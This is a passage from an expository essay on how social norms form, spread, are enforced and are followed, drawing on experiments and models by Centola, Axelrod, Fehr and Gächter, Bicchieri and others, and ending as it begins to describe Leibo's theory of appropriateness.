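Centola and Baronchelli had people play a version of the game online in 2015. Young describes the experiment in *The Evolution of Social Norms* (2015), and Pacific Standard's *Whence 'Spam'?* reports that 510 people took part. In each round, two people saw a picture of the same face and had 20 seconds to suggest a name for it. They earned a reward if their suggestions matched and paid a small penalty if not, and then each saw what the other had suggested. Groups of 24 to 96 people played for 25 rounds. Players did not know who their partners were or what the group as a whole was doing.

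In some groups, the researchers arranged people in a ring and paired each person only with their four nearest neighbours. In others, anyone could be paired with anyone. In a typical ring, small clusters of neighbours matched early, and by the tenth round five names were each established in a different part of the ring. People in a typical fully mixed group matched less often at first, but by the tenth round one name was well ahead, and by the twenty-fourth it had replaced all the others.

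People in a ring network are slow to settle on one name because two equally good names can persist in neighbouring territories. Someone on the border has two neighbours who use one name and two who use the other, so they have no reason to prefer either, and the border moves only by chance. In a group where people mix freely, those who have matched with one partner soon meet others who use a different name, and the most common name spreads through these encounters. Researchers have since had populations of language models play the naming game.

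### How many people does it take to change a convention?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority could overturn a name that a group had already adopted. The researchers ran ten groups of about 20 to 30 people, in which any two members could meet. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates, whose share of the group varied, began using a different one and never gave it up. The new name took over in groups where confederates made up at least about 25 per cent of members. In groups with a smaller share, most people kept the old name.

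A point at which a slightly larger minority produces a completely different outcome is a tipping point. Its position depends partly on how much people remember. Suppose that everyone except the committed minority remembers their last three encounters and uses whichever name was more common in them. If a share p of all plays use the new name, an ordinary person uses it with probability 3p² − 2p³, as in the example of the newcomer who watches three people eating. With a committed share c, the population comes to rest where

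p = c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

One solution is p = 1, where everyone uses the new name. Any other must satisfy (1 − c)(1 − p)(1 + 2p) = 1. Since (1 − p)(1 + 2p) is at most 9/8, there is no other solution once the committed minority, c, exceeds one-ninth of the population, or about 11 per cent. The new name stalls at a sixth of all plays with a committed minority of 10 per cent, but eventually takes over with one of 12 per cent.

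If people remember five encounters instead of three, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 17 per cent, and with eleven it gives 24 per cent. A longer memory makes a run of meetings with the minority less likely to outweigh the other encounters a person remembers. As memory grows, the threshold approaches one half. The experiment's figure of a quarter would therefore fit people who judge by roughly their last dozen encounters, but the threshold can differ in other populations. In the naming game with two words, theorists have calculated a threshold of only about 10 per cent.

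The size of the minority needed to change a convention also depends on payoffs. In the experiment, the names were equally valuable and the stakes were low. If the new convention is worth 3 and the old one 2, people need to see the new one in only 40 per cent of their encounters, instead of half, before they switch, so a smaller minority is enough. A larger minority is needed if the old convention is worth more or if breaking it is dangerous. The calculation also assumes that the minority never gives in, but real campaigners may tire long before their neighbours change their minds.

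### Contagion that needs more than one contact

Whom people meet can matter even more than the size of the minority. Someone who hears a new name once has little reason to give up the old one, whereas one infected contact may be enough to pass on a cold. Centola and the sociologist Michael Macy use the term "complex contagion" for behaviour that people adopt only after contact with several others who have adopted it.

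Suppose a thousand people stand in a ring, and each plays the game in which matching on A gives each player 3 and matching on B gives 2 with the two nearest people on each side. A person switches to A if at least two of these four neighbours play it, since one in four is below the 40 per cent threshold and two in four is above it. At first everyone plays B except three people standing side by side, who play A. Each of the three has two neighbours who play A, so they all stay with it. The person just outside each end of the trio also has two such neighbours and switches to A, which then spreads round the whole ring in the same way.

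Suppose instead that every fifth person, 200 in all, starts with A. No one has more than one neighbour who plays A, so A disappears. Three people who support one another can therefore spread A when 200 isolated people can't. If everyone met at random, about 400 people would have to start with A for it to spread.

### Long standstills and sudden changes

People's incentive to do what others do can keep a norm fixed for decades and then cause it to be replaced quickly. While most people conform, anyone who breaks the norm alone is worse off. Once enough people have switched to a new norm to pass a tipping point, each further switch makes switching more attractive to others.

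How long the standstill lasts depends partly on group size. Suppose one choice in ten is a mistake, and B collapses when at least 40 per cent of a group play A by mistake in the same round. In a group of ten, this happens about once in 78 rounds. In a group of 100 whose members all mix, it would take more than 300 trillion rounds on average. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to change a convention throughout a large population at once, but it may change one in a small community, from which the change can spread.

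A convention can outlive the reason for it. Young notes that Americans continued to retire at 65 in unusually large numbers until well into the 1990s, although a legal change in the early 1960s had made expected benefits roughly equal for retirement at any age from 62 to 65. Many people had come to think of 65 as the normal age. Physical equipment can also make a convention expensive to abandon. New South Wales and Victoria built their railways to different gauges, so passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962.

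Organised groups can change a convention much faster. For centuries, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet because they feared that the girls would otherwise not find good husbands. Imperial edicts against it failed. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose account Young follows, reformers succeeded when they formed societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that joined could give up the custom without ruining its daughter's prospects, because other members' sons could marry her. Foot binding almost vanished within a generation. The societies worked much like the three neighbours in the ring, but they also publicised the harm that binding did.

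*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) allows that norms can change through deliberate intervention from above as well as gradually from below. But an official ban may do little if it doesn't change what people expect of one another. France tried nine times to enforce a ban on duelling in the nineteenth century and failed each time. Politicians and journalists were well placed to speak out against duelling, but they were also among the people with the most to lose, because a man who refused a challenge lost his honour.

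## Why do people punish those who break norms, and what keeps punishment going?

Anyone who shunned a man for refusing a duel might lose a good friend or customer. Punishment takes effort, money or courage, while people who leave it to others benefit from the norm just as much.

### The price of a fine

Suppose four people can each put 10 into a common fund. The organiser adds 60 per cent and divides the total equally, so each contribution of 10 pays 4 to everyone, including the contributor. If all four contribute, each gains 6, but someone who keeps her money while the other three contribute gains 12. Contributing has a net cost of 6 whatever the others do, so if everyone considers only their own payoff, nobody contributes.

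If each of the three contributors pays 1 to take 3 from the defector, she loses 9 and is left with 3, less than the 6 she would have gained by contributing. Each punisher gains 2 from the fund and spends 1 on punishment, while a contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps the full 2. But the defector then loses only 6, exactly what she gained by not contributing, so the threat no longer gives her a reason to contribute.

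Second-order free riding means following a norm while leaving others to punish those who break it. Whenever anyone defects, contributors who never punish do better than punishers because they avoid the losses that come with punishing. If people copy those who do well, punishment should become rarer, and contributions should fall with it. People could also punish the non-punishers, but those who did so would take on further losses.

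People still punish. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a very similar game. In every round, each student had 20 units to contribute or keep, with the same returns and price for fines as in the example. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain from a defector's later good behaviour. Over the six rounds in which students could punish, 84 per cent did so at least once. In the first round, students contributed slightly more than half their money without punishment and close to 60 per cent with it. By the sixth round, about three-quarters contributed 5 units or less when they could not punish, while about three-quarters contributed 15 or more when they could.

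Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at defectors drove the punishment. This explains why people punish, but not how anger that puts the punisher at a disadvantage could have survived. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, suggest that many people are predisposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when punishing leaves them worse off than other members. Theorists disagree about what could sustain such a predisposition.

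### Boldness and vengefulness

In 1986 Robert Axelrod studied the problem with a computer simulation, the norms game. Each of 20 agents had two traits, boldness and vengefulness, which ranged from 0 to 1. In every round, each agent had one opportunity to defect, with a random chance S that any given other agent would see it. The agent defected if its boldness was greater than S. Agents that saw a defection punished it with a probability equal to their vengefulness. The payoffs were:

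- Defecting gave the defector 3 and took 1 from every other agent.
- Punishing took 2 from the punisher and 9 from the defector.

After four rounds, the most successful agents left two copies of themselves, the least successful left none, and the rest left one. Occasional mutations changed the traits.

If all 19 other agents punish every defection they see, a defector gets 3 − 171S on average and each of the others gets −1 − 2S. Agents multiply by doing better than others, so defecting helps an agent only if its lead over the others, 4 − 169S, is positive, which means S must be below about 2.4 per cent. Defections would therefore be very rare in a fully vengeful population. But an agent that does not punish avoids losing 2 each time, so vengefulness tends to fall and boldness to rise. Once everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gets 3 − 19 = −16 per round, instead of the 0 it would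 get if nobody defected.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations, with mixed results, and correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long run. He then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents could now also punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection. Doing so lowered their own score as much as punishing a defector did, and they were equally vengeful in both cases. The norm held in all five runs with the metanorm. Researchers have since looked for metanorms among language models.

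Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran them 1,000 times for up to a million generations. With the metanorm, the original norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed later. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when others are very unlikely to see them. An agent that ignores a defection is then unlikely to get caught too, so forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and can drift downwards by chance.

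The payoffs were also extreme. An agent could gain 3 from defecting in a round, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the metanorm's penalty and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They considered this version more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at those who didn't complain about it. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm last in almost all runs, because agents defected more openly, which gave others more opportunities to catch those who failed to punish.

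These results depend on using one trait for punishing both defectors and non-punishers. If the two kinds of punishment could vary separately, agents that obeyed the norm without giving up payoff to enforce it would probably spread. Mahmoud (2010) re-examined the length of the runs and got different results again. Axelrod's game therefore shows that a metanorm can delay a collapse, but it is weak evidence that it can prevent one.

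### Cooperation, or anything else

Punishment works the same way whatever a norm requires. Suppose a village expects everyone to wear a heavy hat, which benefits nobody and is uncomfortable enough to lower the wearer's welfare by 6 points. If three neighbours would each take 3 points from anyone bareheaded, people are better off wearing the hat, because they lose 6 points instead of 9. Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that almost any behaviour can persist once it is common, if people punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish. Anagnou and Salge note that which behaviour a group enforces then depends on accidents of history. Computer scientists have studied an extreme case called silly rules, which are enforced norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

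This solution requires people to punish non-punishers, then those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, thought this looked like a mathematical trick. They showed that a limited number of stages is enough if people also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. In their model, the share p of people who cooperate, or who punish at a given stage, changes from one generation to the next by

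change in p = p(1 − p)[(1 − D)g + D(2p − 1)]

D is again the strength of conformity. The number g, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much higher or lower the behaviour's payoff is than that of its alternative.

Suppose almost everyone cooperates and nobody punishes. Cooperating then has the greatest possible disadvantage, so g is −1. With p close to 1, the expression in square brackets is about 2D − 1, and cooperation lasts only if D is above one half. Henrich and Boyd consider such strong conformity very unlikely, because it would stop any new practice from spreading.

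Much weaker conformity can sustain punishment, because there is little to punish when nearly everyone cooperates. Suppose that punishing takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, and that people who mean to cooperate fail 1% of the time. Punishers lose payoff only when someone fails to cooperate, so g is about −0.01 × 1/3, or −0.0033. Conformity of about 0.33% is enough to keep people punishing.

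If conformity is weaker still, people can also punish those who fail to punish. They rarely need to, because somebody must first fail to cooperate and somebody else must overlook it. In a group of 20, adding this stage cuts the conformity required to a fifth, and each further stage cuts it to a fifth again. Any amount of conformity is therefore enough to sustain punishment at some stage. People at the stage below then punish to avoid being punished themselves, and the same threat sustains each lower stage and finally cooperation. In this example, extra stages stop helping once a group has 100 members, because lapses are too frequent.

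The evidence that people copy majorities disproportionately is uncertain, but Henrich and Boyd's model requires very little of this copying. A more serious limitation is that a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable, so conformity can explain how punishment persists once it is common but not how it became common.

### Reputation and joining forces

Punishers may also benefit if observers come to see them as fair or formidable partners, and this benefit may outweigh what they lose by punishing. Bowles and Gintis discuss the idea that people punish to signal their quality. Signalling cannot directly explain why Fehr and Gächter's students punished, since they were anonymous, although they may have brought habits from places where others were watching. Reputation also does not explain why people admire someone who defends a useful norm but not someone who enforces a useless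 one, such as wearing heavy hats. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, make a similar point about the link between reciprocity and helpful behaviour.

People can also reduce the burden of punishing by acting together. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups of 18 people who stay together for 25 rounds on average. Potential punishers first give up some of their own payoff to signal that they are willing to punish, and they go ahead only if enough others signal too. The more people join in, the less each one loses. If punishing a defector alone would lower a person's payoff by 12, two people would lose 3 each, and three would lose about 1.33 each.

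This arrangement protects punishers when they are few, because they lose only the cost of signalling. When there are just enough punishers, each has a reason to take part. In the common fund example, three punishers are enough to make contributing more profitable than defecting, but two are not. If the group stays together and the defector starts to contribute, each punisher has spent 1 once and gains 4 in every later round. When there are more punishers than necessary, one could save money by dropping out. The population in the model can therefore settle into a mixture of punishers and second-order free riders who do equally well on average, and both do better than people in a population without punishers.

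If groups form at random, punishers can spread only once they are fairly common. Boyd and his co-authors found that punishers could spread from small numbers if group members were slightly related, to the degree that genetic data suggest for hunter-gatherers.

### Why aren't most norms heavy hats?

If punishment can sustain almost anything, we need to explain why many of the norms people enforce are useful, such as rules about sharing meat or maintaining irrigation channels. One proposed explanation is cultural group selection, in which norms spread because groups that have them do better than groups that don't. In the common fund example, people in a group that enforces contributions gain 6 per round, people in a group that enforces nothing gain 0, and the wearers of heavy hats lose 6.

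Henrich and Boyd describe several ways the better norm could spread. A richer group may grow faster or win wars, and its neighbours may copy its customs because its members are visibly better off. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that conquest would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a custom through a region, but copying could work much faster.

Biologists have long doubted that genetic selection between groups could explain human altruism, because migration soon makes neighbouring groups genetically alike. Selfish people who move into a generous group prosper and multiply. Norms help cultural differences between groups survive migration, because newcomers who ignore the local custom face punishment and those who copy the majority adopt it.

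Some critics argue that advantages to individuals are enough for punishment to evolve. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, ran simulations in which punishers could let some offences pass, defectors could start contributing after punishment, and people belonged to several overlapping groups. Punishment and cooperation evolved without any selection between groups. Punishers lost little by punishing occasionally and could share in the long series of contributions that followed. Many earlier models left out these possibilities, so punishment's failure to evolve in them doesn't show that it requires competition between groups.

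The anthropologist William Durham objected in 1991 that Boyd and Richerson paid too little attention to power. A landlord or a priest may be able to enforce a norm that benefits him and harms most of the group, and the norm may last for as long as he keeps his power.

The theory's supporters can explain how useful norms might replace harmful ones, but they find it harder to show how often this has happened. Foot binding, for instance, lasted for centuries until families organised against it. Competition between groups may therefore favour useful norms on average while leaving many harmful ones in place.

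### Punishment in fifteen societies

Most early experiments on punishment used university students in industrialised countries. Henrich and colleagues ran three games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including nomadic foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and villagers in Fiji. Players were anonymous to one another and played each game once, for a day's local wages.

The third-party punishment game tests whether people will pay to punish someone who has not harmed them. One player has $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A third player has $50 and can pay $10 to take $30 from the first. If the first player gives away $10 and the third player punishes, the first ends up with $60 instead of $90, and the third with $40 instead of $50. A third player who cared only about money would never punish.

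Overall, two-thirds of third players were willing to punish someone who gave nothing. The figure was about 28 per cent among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, but over 90 per cent among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, people punished less often as the split became more equal.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Overall, 56.5 per cent of players would have rejected an offer of a tenth of the money, but in five societies fewer than 15 per cent would have. In six societies, people also became more likely to reject offers as the offers rose above half. Differences in age, sex, education, income and wealth explained only a small part of the variation between populations.

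In the third game, one player decided how much to give another, and no one could punish the choice. People gave more in societies where third parties insisted on more equal divisions. Among societies on the same continent, where the average smallest gift that third players would leave unpunished was 10 percentage points higher, the average gift was about 3 points higher. This fits the idea that punishment and generosity evolve together, but a correlation across so few societies can't show that one caused the other.

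### Punishing the generous

People sometimes punish those who contribute a lot to a common fund. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports an experiment on such contributions with comparable groups of participants in 16 cities. In cities such as Boston, Nottingham and Zurich, people punished mainly those who contributed little. In others, including Muscat and Athens, some people punished high contributors about as much as low ones.

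Some of the punishment of generous players was probably revenge. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the players who had received the most punishment were the most likely to punish generous players. By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh contributed only about a third of their money. Players in Boston ended the experiment with more than two and a half times as much as players in Muscat.

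In some cities, people punished generous contributors as well as defectors, which cancelled the benefit of punishing defectors. Herrmann and colleagues found this more often in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, such as norms against dodging taxes. They concluded that the opportunity to punish benefits a group only where strong norms of cooperation already exist. Fehr and Gächter's results from Zurich therefore do not show what would happen in a group whose members disagree about who deserves punishment.

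### Fines and gossip

Participants in these experiments can usually punish someone by giving up a little money, at a price the experimenter sets. The other person often has no chance to explain, apologise or leave. In a village, confronting a thief may start a feud, while telling friends about him may carry very little risk. Laboratory results show that many people will pay to punish under certain conditions, but not how often people do so elsewhere.

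The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that anthropologists had found little evidence of people punishing others on their own at great loss to themselves. People in small societies more often rely on ridicule, gossip and exclusion. Bowles, Boyd and colleagues, in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, disagreed about how much punishers lose. But both sides recognise that people outside the laboratory often punish together. Boyd notes that they usually talk first, consider whether punishment is likely to work, and hold back unless most of the group thinks it legitimate. In experiments where people can't coordinate, punishment often destroys more money than the extra cooperation brings in.

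Exclusion can benefit the person who does it. Someone who stops lending tools to a neighbour who never returns them keeps her tools, so there is no second-order free riding to explain. But she loses a good deal by shunning him if he is the only person who can mend her roof. Gossip involves little effort or risk for the speaker, but it works only if listeners believe it and change how they treat its target. A false story can also drive out someone who did nothing wrong.

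## What makes an individual follow a norm?

Fines and gossip can explain why people follow norms when others will find out about a breach, but many people also comply when nobody will find out. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested this online. Each participant, alone and anonymous, moved a circle past a traffic light to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions said that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for the green light. Jumping the light hurt nobody and carried no penalty. Even so, between 55 and 70 per cent of participants waited, which cost them about half of what they could have earned. Inattention explains only some of this, because 58 per cent still waited after answering questions about how to earn the most.

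If people complied only to avoid sanctions, nobody who understood the task would have waited at the traffic light. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought children absorb their society's values so thoroughly that they later feel guilt or shame at the thought of breaking a norm. That could explain why people waited, but it implies that people act on their own moral beliefs whatever others expect, and they often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1969 study in which discrimination depended mainly on what people believed society demanded, rather than on what they personally thought was right.

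### Conditional preferences

Bicchieri defines a norm by two beliefs, an empirical expectation that enough others follow it and a normative expectation that enough others think one should. In her view, people prefer to comply when they have both expectations, and may lose that preference when either disappears. For example, if a large group of thieves moved into an honest town, the residents would stop expecting honesty and eventually see no reason to be honest themselves. People differ in how many others they consider "enough".

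Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, set out her formula for how such a person values the outcome of a game when these expectations are in place. In simplified notation, it is

U = π − kL

Here π is the person's own payoff, L is the largest loss that breaking the norm causes anyone other than the person who breaks it, and k ≥ 0 measures how sensitive the person is to the norm.

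Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which someone facing a cooperator gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Suppose the norm is to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator then cuts the cooperator's payoff from 2 to 0, so L is 2 and the defector's utility is 3 − 2k. Cooperating gives 2, which is better whenever k is greater than 0.5. If both players defect, neither breaks the norm, and both still get 1. When k is 1 for both players, the game becomes:

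| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator who meets a defector now gets −2 instead of 0, because the formula also counts other people's breaches. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the best choice depends on what the other player will do. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives 2p − 2(1 − p) on average and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better only when p is above 75 per cent. For any k above 0.5, the required probability is 1/2 + 1/(4k). It is lower for more sensitive people but always above one half, so someone who follows this formula will never cooperate with a stranger who is more likely than not to defect, however strongly they feel about the norm.

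*Social norms and cooperation* also finds that a strong enough preference for following norms can make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, without communication or sanctions. The strength of this preference varies, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) devised a way to measure it in individuals and related it to the same people's behavior in games about trust and sharing.

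### Changing what people expect

The best support for Bicchieri's theory comes from experiments that change people's expectations. In one that she ran with Erte Xiao, participants decided how much money to share with someone who had no say. Some first learned what earlier participants had done, and others learned what earlier participants had said people should do. Both kinds of information affected how much they gave. When participants received both kinds and they conflicted, only the information about what others had done mattered.

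Seeing even one person break a rule can make people less likely to follow it. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) had 7,033 people guide a circle along a path that forked. One branch paid $1 and the other 50 cents, and the rule was to take the branch that paid less. Before choosing, participants saw how seven other people had done the task. They complied less often if one of the seven had broken the rule, although compliance remained high overall.

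An experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez fits the theory less well. Participants played the ultimatum game with $10. Proposers could split the money equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or toss a coin to decide between these splits. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers tossed the coin most often when responders could see that they had done so. When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether an unequal split had come from it, the most common choice was to keep $8 without tossing the coin. These proposers still knew what others thought fair, so many of them seem to have cared mainly about appearing to comply.

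Conditional preferences also do not easily explain why some people comply whatever others do. Gächter and colleagues asked participants whether they would wait at the light if different shares of other people waited, or disapproved of jumping it. The Boar's *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025) reports that about a quarter of people follow rules unconditionally. Bicchieri can reply that people first learn norms in small groups, where others watch them, and then follow them by default until compliance is clearly too great a burden. But then habit explains some of the compliance that her formula attributes to expectations.

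### An evolved norm psychology

In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people genetically inherit psychological mechanisms specifically for dealing with norms. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes describes their model in detail in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), although she rejects it. In their model, one mechanism detects signs of a norm, works out what it requires and stores it as a rule. Another uses the stored rules to detect breaches, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators. The rules themselves come from the community, so whether a child grows up to regard marrying a cousin as normal or forbidden can depend on where the child lives.

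The motive to follow a norm is intrinsic, meaning that people treat compliance as an end in itself. For example, they tip a waiter in a restaurant they will never visit again. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argue that once communities punished breaches, people who learnt the local rules quickly would have avoided more punishment and so might have left more children, who inherited their aptitude for learning rules.

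This theory can explain why children start enforcing rules so early. In several experiments, children watched an adult perform an arbitrary action with an object, and then watched a puppet do it differently. Three-year-olds often objected, saying things like "No, it does not go like this!" The puppet's mistake did them no harm, and nobody had asked them to correct it. Some studies have found similar behaviour at 18 months.

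However, people confuse what is common with what others approve of, which a mechanism dedicated to approval should not do. When children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some explained that this was "not allowed". Adults do something similar. In one experiment, they saw imaginary hunting tools of different lengths and how well each worked. Their idea of a normal length blended how common the lengths were with how well they worked. Supporters of an evolved norm psychology could reply that our ancestors did better by mistaking some habits for rules than by missing real rules. Heyes objects that they would need to say in what conditions this was true, and show that people make the mistake in those conditions today.

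### The things "we" do

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose group ran several of the protest experiments, explains norms through shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal with others and to understand it as something "we" are doing. A child who plays a game with a partner expects both of them to keep to it, because the game belongs to both. As children begin to identify with a larger group, they see its customs in the same way. On this account, a child who corrects the puppet is speaking for "us", which explains why she objects to a mistake that does her no harm.

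In *I Know I Should*, Leibo, Levine and colleagues describe research on joint action by John Michael, Luca Tummolini and others, which suggests that acting together is enough to create a sense of commitment. When two people assemble a table, each must adapt to what the other is about to do. This makes their expectations of each other obvious, and both become reluctant to disappoint the other.

It is less clear why someone alone at a screen would feel bound by a stranger's rule about a traffic light. Bicchieri and colleagues also used the forked-path experiment to test whether group membership mattered. They divided people by whether they saw a striped dress in a photograph as blue and black or as white and gold. In a pilot study, people favoured their own side when dividing a dollar, about as much as Democrats and Republicans favoured theirs. But a rule-breaker from the other side reduced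 compliance as much as one from their own. If people complied mainly out of loyalty to their group, the rule-breaker's group should have made a difference. This is only indirect evidence against Tomasello, since the rule came from the experimenters and belonged to neither group.

### Learning to think about norms

Everyone in this debate agrees that people learn particular norms from others. Heyes argues that they also learn from others how to think about norms in general. She calls such a culturally learned way of thinking a cognitive gadget. Reading shows that people can acquire an important mental skill this way, because writing is far too recent for genes specific to reading to have evolved.

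In her account, children first follow norms through processes that many animals share. A Victorian child who stands up when an adult enters the room gets smiles and attention. After many repetitions, standing up in that situation feels pleasant, and the child does it even if nobody smiles. Unfamiliar behaviour tends to make children uneasy, and they are less friendly to people who behave unusually. None of this requires the child to know there is a rule. Later, conversations with adults and other children teach them to think about what people may and must do, and they learn to interpret their vague unease as guilt or indignation.

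Brain studies fit the first part of this account. When people learn that others share their opinion of a face or a piece of music, their brains respond much as they do to food or money. Comparisons between cultures support the second part. In one study, children in China were more likely by the age of three to help people they had seen helping others, while children in Germany did this only at five. Conversation seems to matter within a culture too. Moral reasoning developed further among 10- to 15-year-olds whose parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood them. An inherited mechanism could also develop faster with more practice, so these findings support Heyes but do not refute her opponents.

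Three-year-olds protest at the puppet's mistakes before they have had much chance to learn from such conversations. Heyes suggests that they find the puppet's action unpleasantly unfamiliar, and have learned that words such as "no" and "must" make others stop. To test this, she proposes first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If ordinary learning produces the protests, the children should then object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If children have an inherited drive to act like the people around them, the rewards should make little difference.

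Critics have also asked why genes wouldn't have taken over some of this learning if thinking about norms has been useful for so long. Heyes answers by citing research showing that snakes attract attention more readily than flowers do, but that people learn to fear either in the same way and lose the fear at the same rate. Evolution therefore seems to have changed what people notice more than how they learn.

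### Keeping other people predictable

The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy supply. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) argue that it uses more to deal with unexpected events than with expected ones. People can avoid some surprises by behaving as others expect. Suppose Amelia knows roughly how Bob behaves. He will probably carry on as before if she does what he expects, but otherwise he may change his behaviour in ways she can't foresee.

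In their model, the surprise that Bob causes Amelia is proportional to |b − q|, where b is a list of the features of Amelia's behaviour and q is Bob's prediction of that list. Say Bob expects her to arrive on time, shake his hand, take off her coat and sit down. If she does all of this except take off her coat, the difference is 1. If she also stays standing, the difference is 2, and she can expect twice as much surprise from Bob in return.

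With experience, people come to feel uneasy when they are about to violate others' expectations, which Theriault and colleagues call a "sense of should". This theory avoids the problem of second-order free riding because nobody has to give anything up to punish a person who breaks a norm. Others only have to react naturally. The theory also explains why people keep to customs that nobody enforces, such as suppressing a cough in a quiet hallway. IAI's *Our brains use morality to save energy* gives the example of a Halloween party, where being the only guest with or without a costume can feel bad, depending on what the other guests expect.

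But breaking a norm doesn't always make other people harder to predict. A driver who parks in front of a fire station knows what will happen to her car. Theriault and colleagues accept that people can sometimes foresee the reaction to a breach, but think that complying is usually the easier way to keep others predictable. They also accept that surprising people can be useful or funny, and that others might take advantage of someone who always did as they expected. The wish for predictability therefore competes with other motives, and the model doesn't show how strong it is. *The epistemic value of conformity* (Tummolini and Pezzulo, 2021) discusses how fragile a motive is when it depends on reducing uncertainty.

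### Which findings separate the theories?

The fact that people follow norms when no one is watching does little to separate these theories. People who are alone may still think about what others expect, have an inherited motive to comply, have learnt to enjoy complying, or feel uneasy out of habit. The theory of appropriateness instead explains their compliance as pattern completion. Every known society has norms, but this doesn't show which theory is right either, because people with similar minds and problems could have developed norms independently many times.

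Cases in which people do one thing and approve of another are more informative. Participants in Bicchieri and Xiao's experiment followed what others had done. Theriault and colleagues' theory would predict this, since people probably base their predictions of someone's behaviour on what others usually do. The result also fits Bicchieri's theory, in which approval is not enough if people don't expect others to comply. A motive to comply for its own sake explains it less well. People with that motive might stop complying if widespread breaches showed that the norm had lapsed, but even one breach among seven people reduced compliance, and that is weak evidence of a lapse.

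That some people waited at the traffic light whatever others did is evidence for an intrinsic motive, but it doesn't show whether that motive is inherited or learned. In 2025 Leibo and colleagues still considered it unclear whether people follow norms through general learning or dedicated mechanisms. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (Westra and Andrews, 2022) proposes an approach that allows for several kinds of process. This would fit the traffic-light results, in which some people would stop waiting once they saw enough others jump the light, while others would wait regardless.

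## What does the theory of appropriateness say, and does it improve on incentives?

The theory of appropriateness describes how people decide what a situation calls for, without assuming that they are trying to maximise anything. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind developed it with a team that includes computer scientists and psychologists. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models people as if each had a large language model in their head, which takes in the present situation and produces whatever would normally come next. On this view, someone waits at a red light when nobody is watching because that is what people like her do at red lights. In 2026, Leibo and colleagues argued that the theory can explain everything that incentives explain, with fewer assumptions.

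### Five facts about norms

The theory sets out to explain five facts:

- Context dependence: what is appropriate varies with the situation, the person's role and the culture. A man may complain about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily has probably gone too far.
- Arbitrariness: many norms could have been different. Some places of worship require visitors to take off their hats, and others require them to put one on. People can still care deeply about such rules. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century Russia accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers they used to make the sign of the cross.
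- Automaticity: people usually act appropriately without thinking about it. A traveller stranded in Dallas may ring an old friend there at once. In Tokyo she may hesitate, because she doesn't know how a Japanese friend would take the call.
- Dynamism: norms can last for generations and then change within a few years. US states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, which allowed researchers to show that legalisation itself changed people's attitudes.
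- Sanctioning: people express approval and disapproval of what others do, often when the person concerned can't hear them.

Other theories can explain several of these facts. Young's model, for instance, produces arbitrary conventions and sudden changes, but it relies on payoffs.

### How Alice chooses a piece of fruit

Leibo and colleagues describe everything that happens to a person, and everything the person does, as text. When a new observation arrives, the simulated person, whom they call an actor, goes through these steps:

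1. The observation, o, enters the global workspace, z, which holds whatever bears on the present decision.
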